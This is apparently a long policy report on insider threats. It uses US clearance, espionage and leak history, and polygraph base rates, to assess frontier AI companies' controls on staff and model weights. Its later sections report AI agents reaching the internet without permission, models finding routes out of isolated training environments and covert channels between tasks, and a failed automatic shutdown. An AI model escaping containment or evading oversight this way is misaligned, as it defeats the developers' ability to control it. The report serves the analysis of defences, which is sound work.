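The US government protects its secrets much as it protects its pathogens, but on a far larger scale. About 9,000 people have approved access to select agents. A little over 4 million were eligible to see classified information in 2019, according to a government count.

Since 2010, four people who passed this system's strictest checks have each taken large amounts of secret material. None is known to have done it for money or for a foreign government.

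### How the clearance system works

A candidate for a security clearance fills in a long form about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), compare the answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the candidate and people who know them.

An adjudicator then decides whether to trust the person, using 13 guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, criminal conduct and past security violations. Few problems lead to automatic refusal, because adjudicators weigh the whole record. In the mid-2010s, the intelligence agencies that published refusal rates reported figures from below 1% to about 10%.

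A clearance does not entitle anyone to see everything at its level. The most sensitive intelligence is divided into compartments that each require separate approval. People also need a work-related reason to see the information, a principle called "need to know" that closely resembles least privilege. Under a 1995 presidential order, whoever holds the information decides whether someone else needs it.

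That rule made sense when somebody had to hand over a folder, but people on a shared network can often open files without asking anyone. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) called the old approach insufficient for this reason. Agencies had also come under pressure to share more after the September 11, 2001 attacks, because several had held separate pieces of information about the hijackers.

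Until recently, investigators re-examined people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these periodic reviews. Computers regularly search criminal, financial, travel and other records and alert an analyst when something new appears. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all of its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people. If 2% of them triggered an alert in a year, analysts would have 72,000 alerts to examine.

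Agencies also monitor what people do on classified computers, and a 2011 order requires them to run programmes for detecting insider threats. Some, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), give their staff polygraph tests, which record breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions.

### American spies since 1947

The best public data on who betrays this trust come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Defense Department set it up in 1986, after discovering that Navy radioman John Walker had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years.

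*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed or attempted espionage or related offences since 1947, using public information collected by PERSEREC. Most had been convicted, but some had defected, died or received immunity. Herbig grouped them by when they began, and the table gives each motive's share of all the motives she recorded. Many people had more than one motive.

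| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Grievance, usually about work | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Pleasing someone | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Recognition | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Money has remained the most common motive, but loyalty, recognition and the wish to please someone account for a growing share of cases. This is partly because prosecutors have increasingly charged people over leaks, illegal exports and undeclared work for foreign governments. Money is also not always a simple motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who made millions from the Soviet Union, later said he valued the money for what it showed about him.

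These figures cover only the cases that became public, but they can give a rough base rate of spying among people with clearances. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, 37 are known to have held a clearance at the time, or about 1.4 a year. If some 3 million people held clearances in a typical year, about one in 2 million of them began spying each year and was later found out.

At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would expect one such case every 420 years. If the true rate were 20 times higher, because most spies go undetected, it would expect one every 21 years. A leading AI company might have more, since foreign intelligence services have good reason to concentrate on a few companies with valuable models.

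### When people decide to spy

Few spies seem to have planned their crime before they were hired. Herbig and Wiskoff studied 150 cases in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002) and concluded that, with a few exceptions, people do not apply for clearances intending to spy. They did not say exactly how many exceptions there were. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (2019) after studying 83 people who took Defense Department material without permission between the 1980s and 2017.

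The exceptions can do great harm. The 2002 and 2017 studies name at least six people who were already working for a foreign service when they sought a clearance or a job that led to one. That is about 3% of the 209 cases, but the true share could be higher because public accounts often leave out when a person decided to spy. Three of the six worked for Cuba. One, Ana Montes, became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. Another, Kendall Myers, joined the State Department on Cuban instructions and spied with his wife for about 30 years.

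A more typical offender is Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who worked as a defence contractor in Hawaii. In 2011, at 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference and began an affair with her. He later gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defences. No investigation at the start of his career could have revealed a relationship that began decades later. Just over half of the offenders who began after 1990 were at least 40 when they started.

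One-off screening therefore misses the period when most people change. Herbig and Wiskoff argued for spending less on first applications and more on watching people who already have access. PERSEREC was developing an early version of continuous vetting at the time, so the centre had an interest in this conclusion, but the spies' ages and careers support it.

However, repeating the same investigation is not enough. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling secrets to the Soviet Union and East Germany, despite his lavish spending. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant, passed a reinvestigation three years after he began spying. Herbig and Wiskoff pointed out that investigators were judging general reliability, which is a different task from catching a competent spy.

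Checks can make things worse. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, a heavily indebted engineer, feared that his next reinvestigation would cost him his clearance and his job, so he offered secrets to people he thought were Soviet agents. Edward Lee Howard lost his CIA job after a polygraph and took revenge by spying. The checks had correctly identified two troubled people, but neither employer had a safe way to handle what came next. An employer that removes someone's access also has to consider what that person already knows. Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began, ten relied on their memory of classified work.

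Continuous vetting can find an arrest or a debt sooner, but these are weak signs of spying. Herbig found reports of debt trouble in a third of the 209 cases. If 10% of the 3.6 million people enrolled had similar trouble, that would be 360,000 people, and at the known rate fewer than one of them a year would become a spy. Analysts can use such an alert to offer help or ask questions, but not to conclude that someone is disloyal.

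Behaviour at work may be more informative. Jaros and colleagues found that 65 of their 83 cases (78%) included at least one sign from a list used to assess threats of violence, such as worrying remarks or a major life event. In 32 cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change before the arrest. Nearly a quarter of the offenders had told someone outside the scheme what they were doing. But there was no comparison group of honest employees, so nobody can tell how many of them would have shown the same signs.

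### Manning, Snowden, Martin and Teixeira

A CIA article on the psychology of leaking distinguishes spies, who pass information secretly, from leakers, who make it public, and "spillers", who disclose it without meaning to. Spillers are careless insiders, while many leakers count as contrarian because they act on a belief and expect no payment.

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes secret documents. She objected to how the United States was fighting its wars, and a video of a helicopter attack that killed two journalists had shocked her. Her officers knew about her angry outbursts and threats of violence but dealt with each episode separately. They had doubts about sending her to Iraq but did so because the Army was short of analysts. Supervision at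 her base was so lax that nobody stopped her from copying entire archives.

Edward Snowden, who maintained computer systems for the NSA as a contractor, leaked to journalists in 2013. He took an estimated 1.7 million documents and said he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance. Herbig describes his growing disillusionment, but colleagues do not appear to have recognised it as a danger. His job gave him wide access, and nobody else had to approve what he copied. Snowden is a partial exception to the rule that people do not join with a plan. He told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had accepted his last contracting job to gather evidence, but by then he had held a clearance for years.

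Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took about 50 terabytes of material over two decades and kept it in his house, car and shed. The FBI arrested him in August 2016. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors never showed that he had given any of it to anyone, and his lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. Press reports mentioned heavy drinking and an unpaid tax bill, yet he kept his clearance through jobs at several contractors.

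Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secrets about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group. He appears to have wanted to inform and impress his friends. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

| Person | Apparent motive | Warning signs | Main control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
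| Manning (2010) | Objection to the wars, during a personal crisis | Outbursts, threats and her officers' doubts | Supervision of a secure workplace |
| Snowden (2013) | Objection to surveillance | Few that colleagues recognised | Limits on what one administrator could copy |
| Martin (arrested 2016) | Hoarding | Reports of drinking and tax debt | Checks on what staff took home |
| Teixeira (2023) | Recognition from friends | Four incidents at work and concerns in his background check | Need to know, and reporting by colleagues |

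Manning and Snowden were clearly contrarian insiders. Martin and Teixeira also broke rules knowingly and without payment, but neither seems to have acted on principle. Their cases show that some insiders want to have secrets, or to be known for having them.

Whether the leaks did more harm than good is a separate question. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that one programme Snowden had revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, was illegal, and Congress ended it. His critics say that terrorist groups changed how they communicated and that the NSA lost years of work as a result. The leaks could have exposed an illegal programme and also done this damage, since he took far more than anyone needed to judge the telephone programme.

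Manning and Snowden developed their opinions on the job, so better background checks would probably not have excluded them for those opinions. Limits on copying would have worked regardless of motive. Computer monitoring is only part of enforcing such limits. Jaros and colleagues found that offenders most often carried material out of the building, and they recommended random physical inspections. A commission had proposed routine searches in 1985, but the Defense Department did not adopt them, presumably because so many people pass through its buildings, including more than 25,000 a day at the Pentagon.

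Random inspections are most useful against someone who, like Martin, removes material repeatedly. If guards inspect one departure in 100 and always find what they are looking for, a person who removes something once has a 1% chance of being caught, while someone who does it every week for two years has a 65% chance. Inspections would therefore offer little protection against a single large theft, such as the removal of a complete set of model weights.

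### What Teixeira's colleagues saw

Teixeira's case is the best documented of the four. The Air Force Inspector General interviewed members of his unit and reconstructed what they had known.

Teixeira needed access to a Top Secret network to maintain it, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. Some colleagues wrongly believed that anyone with the right clearance could read whatever they found there. The unit added to the confusion by inviting technicians to weekly intelligence briefings so they would better understand why their work mattered. On night shifts, staff could spend hours alone, and nobody monitored what they printed.

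He began posting secrets around February 2022. That summer, a colleague saw him reading intelligence reports and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down. On September 15, someone saw him copying intelligence onto a note. Colleagues told him to shred it but never checked what it said or whether he shredded it. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that people there wondered how he knew so much. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. On January 30, 2023, a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

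Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents, but security officials never received them. After the January incident, the squadron gave those officials a much milder account, so they did not investigate. The Inspector General concluded that three people understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to report in full. Some colleagues feared that security officials might "overreact".

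Other reasons were more mundane. Air Force rules conflicted on whether to report a problem to a supervisor or a security official. Formal discipline for someone in Teixeira's position required approval from another unit in Maryland, which took time, so an informal memo was easier. DCSA had found some negative information during his background check but, as usual, had not shared it with his unit, so his supervisors judged each incident without knowing about it.

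Full reporting would not have prevented the leak, because Teixeira had been posting for about five months before anyone noticed anything. But a proper report in September would have come four months before he started posting photographs of documents, and the Inspector General estimated that such a report could have shortened the leak by several months.

Teixeira's supervisors did not know that he was posting secrets online, as CBS News noted in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. They saw a young man who was too interested in intelligence, and they may have thought a warning was proportionate. Hindsight makes their response hard to judge fairly, as it does with the June alert at OpenAI, but their ignorance is a weaker excuse by January, when Teixeira had already ignored two orders to stop.

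The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also removed the wing's commander and reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units. Punishing people for staying silent may encourage others to report, but only if they also trust the security office to respond sensibly.

People were also reluctant to report colleagues in earlier cases. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, recalled that people twice walked in while he was photographing documents, apologised and left. But colleagues of Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, reported his constant photocopying and his boasts about foreign agents, and he went to prison for eight years. Herbig and Wiskoff cited a national poll in which people divided evenly between reporting a colleague's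 security violation at once and speaking to the colleague first, which did not stop Teixeira when his superiors tried it.

### Looking up partners and celebrities

Curiosity alone can lead people to misuse their access. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Grassley that the agency had confirmed 12 cases since 2003 of staff deliberately misusing its surveillance systems. Several had looked up partners or former partners. One person searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practise. Another checked a foreign telephone number she had found in her husband's phone because she suspected he was having an affair.

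In 2008, contract workers at the State Department similarly opened the passport files of presidential candidates. An alarm on the records of well-known people exposed the workers. A former employee who later admitted viewing about 200 people's files said he had been idly curious.

Twelve cases in almost 11 years is a small number for an agency of about 30,000 people, roughly one a year for every 27,000 staff. That is still about 80 times the known rate of spying among people with clearances. The comparison is rough, because many NSA employees could not use these systems and both figures leave out people who were never caught. Several of the 12 cases were discovered only because the person confessed.

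These searches were more like the Discord group's use of Claude Mythos Preview than like espionage. The people involved had no plan to harm their employer and would have passed a loyalty test. An alarm on unusual searches can catch such people, as it did at the State Department, but only if someone has already decided which records or models a curious person is likely to look for.

### The polygraph and the base-rate problem

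The polygraph is supposed to reveal what records and colleagues cannot. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee found that it detects deception much better than chance but far from perfectly. Most of the studies the committee reviewed tested people about a specific event, such as a mock theft. The committee thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening, where examiners ask general questions about a person's past.

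The committee gave an example of how even a fairly accurate test can flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and sets the test to catch 80% of spies. At that setting, the test catches eight spies and misses two, but it also flags 16% of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 1,598 people. The agency then has 1,606 suspects and cannot tell from the test which eight are spies.

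If the agency raises the threshold for failing someone, only 39 innocent people fail, but it catches just two of the ten spies.

The same arithmetic applies to a company with 5,000 employees.

| Group tested | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of 10,000 with 10 spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 200 |
| Company of 5,000 with 5 spies | 4 | 1 | 799 | 1 in 200 |
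| Company of 5,000 with 1 spy | 0.8 on average | 0.2 on average | 800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same company, stricter standard | 0.2 on average | 0.8 on average | 20 | 1 in 100 |

A company with no spies would also flag about 800 people, so it could not tell from the number flagged whether it had any. The low base rate causes the same problem in personality tests for laboratory staff.

Testing the 800 people again would help if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. About 128 innocent people would then fail both times, but the chance of catching the one spy would fall to 64%. In practice, someone who was nervous during the first test is likely to be nervous during the second, so the improvement would be smaller.

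The company would have to investigate the 800, suspend them or ignore the result. Suspending 16% of its staff could do it more harm than many leaks would. If it ignored the result, the test would achieve nothing, and the 4,200 people who passed might receive more trust than they deserved. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow, and Cuba gave Montes practice tests during her training.

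The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that testing can still be useful, because people sometimes confess when they expect the machine to expose them, and others may behave better when they know a test is coming. Both effects depend on people believing that the machine works, whether or not it does. A 1988 US law also prevents most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff.

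The arithmetic applies to any screening method, including software that looks for unusual behaviour. False alarms are more tolerable when they can be checked quickly. If an analyst can dismiss each of 800 computer alerts in ten minutes, clearing them all takes about 133 hours. But a false alarm about someone's honesty can damage their career.

### Deterrence that nobody can see

Defenders of the clearance system say that critics count its failures and overlook its successes. Nobody can list the people who decided not to spy because they expected to be caught, or who never applied because they knew they would be refused. The public record would look the same whether clearances and monitoring stopped nine in ten potential spies or stopped none in a workforce that had a tenth as many.

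This is a reasonable argument, but it would justify any security measure, including useless ones. Herbig was encouraged that only 18% of people who began spying after 1990 lasted at least five years, compared with 37% of those who began before 1980. However, someone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by the end of her study, and the most successful recent spies may still be undiscovered. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, began working for Cuba in 1983, but her indictment did not become public until 2013.

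Punishment may also deter contrarian insiders less than it deters people who want money. Snowden watched the government prosecute Manning and still leaked, but he learned from the case to leave the country before his name came out. Someone who believes that a disclosure is a moral duty may accept a long prison sentence for making it.

Agencies could learn more by studying minor violations, which are frequent enough to measure. For example, they could inspect staff more often at some randomly chosen sites than at others and compare how much classified material leaves each site without permission. This would test whether people change their behaviour when they expect a check, though it would not measure espionage directly.

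### Delay, lost talent and too many secrets

The clearance system is slow. In 2018 the backlog of unfinished investigations exceeded 700,000, and in 2024 a Top Secret clearance still typically took about eight months, roughly twice the government's target. A candidate with other offers may not wait that long, and an employer that needs people urgently may be tempted to lower its standards, as Manning's officers did.

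The system also excludes many people who would do no harm. With few exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. Foreign ties also count against citizens, and there is some basis for this. Naturalised citizens made up 17% of the spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's study but only 3.8% of the population. Taken at face value, this makes them about five times as likely to spy as people born American. But even if that ratio held among clearance holders, which nobody has shown, only about one naturalised citizen in 470,000 would become a known spy each year. An AI company that excluded foreign-born researchers would lose a large share of its best staff to avoid a very small risk from each.

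Officials who can restrict information tend to restrict too much of it, because they may lose their jobs for failing to protect a dangerous document but face no penalty for classifying a harmless one. In the mid-2010s, federal employees made around 50 million classification decisions a year. Thomas Kean, who led the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

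Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at Guantánamo Bay, went to prison for six months after he secretly sent a civil rights lawyer the names of 551 detainees in 2005. He believed the government was illegally denying them legal help. The Pentagon released the names the following year, after a lawsuit. Diaz admitted that he could have objected in other ways, but the government had also kept secret names it could safely publish.

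Overclassification weakens security in two ways. Staff who regularly see harmless material marked secret may stop taking the label seriously. And when ordinary work requires secret documents, the government has to clear more people, which increases the chance that one of them will leak something dangerous.

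## What frontier AI companies do about insiders now

Each AI company writes its own rules for staff, whereas American intelligence agencies share one set of clearance rules. The public sees the companies' rules mainly through their safety frameworks, which describe how each company will manage the most serious risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 criteria to compare the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These documents can be brief about staff; OpenAI's, for example, covers insider threats in three sentences.

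### How two controls can stop one employee

Two-person approval works best when a computer enforces it. The company encrypts the weights, and its systems unlock them only after a second authorised person approves the request. An employee acting alone then cannot open them, whether the motive is money, principle or a deadline. The company can also make each permission expire, so someone who needed the weights for a week in March cannot open them in June. It has to apply the same rule to the approval system's administrators, who could otherwise approve their own requests.

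Model weights are far larger than the test scores, charts and samples of text that researchers mostly need to take out. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights without disrupting much work. The table shows the effect for a model that fills 2 terabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the whole model | Share sent in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | All of it |
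| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 18% |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 1.8% |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 0.18% |

The limit only slows the transfer, so somebody still has to notice it and stop it. If that takes an hour, a limit of 10 megabytes per second would let out less than 2% of the file, which would probably be of little use to anyone. A compressed copy takes less time to send, so the company has to base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model. It also needs physical security, because a network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying equipment out of the building.

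Limits are harder to set on the computers that serve customers, because those computers send out a large volume of answers all day. Limits work better where a few researchers handle an unreleased model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe these two controls. Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The table also draws on Anthropic's announcements and policy from May 2025, when the company introduced protections called ASL-3, which it still promises to maintain or improve.

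| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may reach the weights | Authorised people; number not given | Authorised people; number not given |
| Second approval | Required for access to weights | "Multi-party approval" among the controls on weights |
| Outgoing data | A limit on volume, which Anthropic called preliminary in 2025 | Restricted by default wherever models run |
| Vetting | An insider risk programme | Screening and regular training for employees and contractors |
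| Monitoring | Central logs, with AI looking for worrying behaviour by insiders, as a goal | Monitoring for unusual activity |
| Insiders excluded | Since May 2025, people with access to systems that process weights | None named |

We would need the missing numbers to estimate the risk, because two-person approval offers different protection in a group of 50 than in a group of 1,000. OpenAI also does not say how often it rescreens staff or what the screening involves.

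Anthropic has the more ambitious monitoring plan. It wants to record all critical work on developing its models and have AI search the records for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. But this is one of several public goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which become strictest once AI can replace a company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe.

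Anthropic's strongest statement about insiders is among these recommendations. The company says it cannot commit to following them alone, because a careful company that paused might fall behind careless ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy did commit Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk.

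The two companies also differ on who has the final say over risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer must both approve the company's regular risk reports and any resulting plans to develop or release models. This resembles a two-person rule, but the officer is an employee and may find it hard to refuse the chief executive. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and an independent trust must also approve the report.

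Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The internal group can warn management about a risky release but cannot block it.

### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves its ASL-3 security standard was supposed to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. On its website, Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote.

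Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used the word "sophisticated" misleadingly, to describe an insider's access rather than their skill. Insiders counted as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic promised protection against employees without such access, but its standard excluded those who had it, who would find theft easiest.

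Anthropic gave two reasons. ASL-3 is partly meant to keep people from using a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and the company thought this danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They were more likely to get one through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft, and only a few employees could steal the weights. The other danger was a model that sabotages the company's own research, which does not require theft.

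The first reason holds for a spy who hands the weights to one government, but not for a contrarian insider who publishes them. LLaMA and miqu both reached the public within days of a single upload, so one employee could create the large group of unrestricted users that Anthropic was worried about. The company may be right that none of its staff would do this, but that claim about their character needs separate evidence.

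The timing also looked bad, because Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model eight days later. When a company lowers a standard just before it has to meet it, people may suspect that it could not have met the old one. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic first read the standard closely when it was about to apply it.

A second dispute concerned the word "insider". Anthropic runs its models partly on computers owned by large technology companies, some of them competitors. Its 2025 policy included a commitment to protect against corporate espionage, but it was unclear whether a cloud company's employees counted as corporate spies, whom the standard covered, or as insiders, whom it might not. One critic guessed that most readers would think the exclusion applied to 50 to 100 people, and that under the wider reading it would apply to 2,000 to 3,000. The opposing view was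 that anyone with authorised access is an insider, which is also how CISA uses the word.

If each person had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the yearly risk of theft would be 1% for 100 people and 22% for 2,500.

Anthropic has since stopped using detailed lists to define its future protections because it found them too rigid. The exclusion now appears only in the policy's record of past changes, but the company designed the ASL-3 protections with that exclusion in mind. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which is supposed to withstand insiders.

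### OpenAI's changes after its 2026 incidents

OpenAI published its governance framework on May 28, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework described outgoing connections as restricted by default, but at about the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The restriction could have existed and still had a gap, so a published control tells us little until someone has tested it.

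After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI changed its research network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company cut standing privileges, meaning access that people or programs keep whether or not they currently need it. The company also removed vulnerable services that many tests had shared, and redesigned the network so that a single break-in would not open a route to the internet. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

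In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that staff be required to document the safety of each major run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, before continuing it. This could help with a problem from July, when staff resumed testing after fixing only the flaws they knew about. Reviewers can question a written safety case, though a hurried team can also fill in a form without thinking.

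OpenAI then moved its most sensitive training offline and had its own models attack the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The results were embarrassing for a newly strengthened system, but OpenAI learned of the weaknesses from its own test rather than from another company's announcement.

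The fullest account of the new arrangements is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving an order. If the control system fails, output from research models stops.

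The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, so the faster switch would not have helped in September if the person on duty thought the run had already stopped. The automatic pause is more useful if it works, but the automatic shutdown in September did not.

Most of these changes are meant to restrain models, but they also protect against careless insiders, because a tired engineer no longer has to notice every alert or set up every connection correctly. They offer less protection against a contrarian insider who has permission to change the monitoring system, unless a second person must approve the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security, isolated test environments and code review among the barriers to a misbehaving model, and each can also stop a person.

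### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Google DeepMind ties its plans to RAND's security levels. In its September 2025 framework, it recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could seriously help someone make biological weapons, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. It added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

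RAND did not design SL2 to withstand insiders, so Google DeepMind's recommendation for models that might help with biological weapons has much the same gap as Anthropic's exclusion. Google DeepMind's gap attracted less attention because the company never wrote it down.

Google's everyday security may be better than its framework requires, but the company has failed to notice a malicious insider before. According to prosecutors, an engineer named Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about Google's AI computing systems in May 2022, and Google did not discover this until December 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He took designs, not model weights, so a limit based on the size of a model would probably not have stopped him.

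Meta's February 2025 framework restricts access to a "core research team" when the company judges a model to be high-risk. For the most dangerous models, Meta promises to stop development and give only a small number of experts access. It also promises to protect these models from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition is a large loophole, because strict controls on staff nearly always cost money and slow down work.

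xAI said in its August 2025 framework that its security was good enough to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. An employee acting alone is a non-state actor, so the promise seems to cover insiders. It is too general for an outsider to check.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models, but its employees could still leak an unreleased model or the methods behind it. DeepSeek reportedly restricted some employees' foreign travel in 2025 and held their passports. These restrictions may make it harder for foreign companies to recruit its staff, but they do not prevent employees from sending files to outsiders.

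### Ideas in people's heads

The limits that protect weights do little to protect ideas. A description of a new training method might fill ten kilobytes, which would take a hundredth of a second to send even at the slowest speed in the table above. An employee can also remember the method without copying any files.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, are valuable. A RAND study of them cited evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, learning two years' worth of a company's methods could let a competitor match its results with an eighth of the computing they would otherwise need.

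RAND listed 44 ways such ideas could escape. The experts it consulted thought it highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, to obtain them through people or by exploiting weaknesses in how companies manage staff. Many of the people involved would be careless insiders, such as a researcher who says too much at a conference or over dinner. Two-person approval and background checks would not prevent this.

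Staff who leave for a competitor also take what they know with them. California law does not let most employers forbid such moves, so a researcher can leave one AI company and start at another within days. Taking trade secrets is illegal, but researchers will still remember which experiments failed, and it is hard to prove where an idea came from.

RAND mainly recommends dividing information into compartments, as intelligence agencies do. It proposed five security levels for ideas, separate from its levels for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice, which RAND thought most leading developers might already follow. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme for detecting insider threats. The top two could require isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations. A company might reasonably choose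 level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas if it thinks thieves want the weights more.

Compartments hinder safety as well as research. They could cause more warnings to miss the people who need them, as happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

In July, Anthropic replaced its promise to show complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees, partly because the company was growing. Other staff see a version with a few sensitive details removed. This reduces the number of people who can leak those details, but also the number who can notice if the company has made a mistake about them.

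### What the law requires

GovAI points out that companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for new laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws require some attention to insiders but leave most of the details to the companies.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them, and the buildings and computers that house them, an adequate level of cybersecurity. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. The company must state which attackers its security is meant to withstand, and these must include insiders. The code recommends four measures against insider threats:

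- background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain it
- training that helps staff recognise and report insider threats
- isolated environments that prevent a model from copying itself out
- checks for tampering in training data

The code also recommends that companies limit how many people can work directly with unreleased weights, review everyone's access at least every six months, and set up alerts for copies sent to devices the company does not manage. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

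The code does not say how capable an insider the company must be able to stop. A developer could try to satisfy it by protecting the weights only from staff who have no access to them, as Anthropic did in its 2025 policy. A regulator might not accept this, since the code's background checks apply to people who have access.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

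California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". They must follow it or pay up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require vetting, two-person approval or any particular level of security.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an employee took a complete model and nobody had yet been harmed, this part of the law would not require the company to report it.

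A law that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements" and describes practices that go further in a separate document. Anthropic also handles legal requirements separately from its main policy. Vague wording does not remove all legal risk, however. The lawsuit California filed in November concerns OpenAI's conduct as well as its statements, alleging that the company misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

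### Outside estimates and audited practice

No public audit has rated a leading AI company on RAND's scale. The best available estimate is still an informal one from May 2025, in which Thiergart judged that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published a month earlier, depicted a leading American company working towards SL3 in early 2026 and still far from protection against hostile states. The two agree, but they may rely on the same conversations among a small group of experts.

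Both estimates are also more than a year old. Companies have added controls since then, and the incidents of 2026 exposed weaknesses that outsiders had not known about. But none of those incidents led to a known theft of weights, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies rate on a scale that measures protection against theft.

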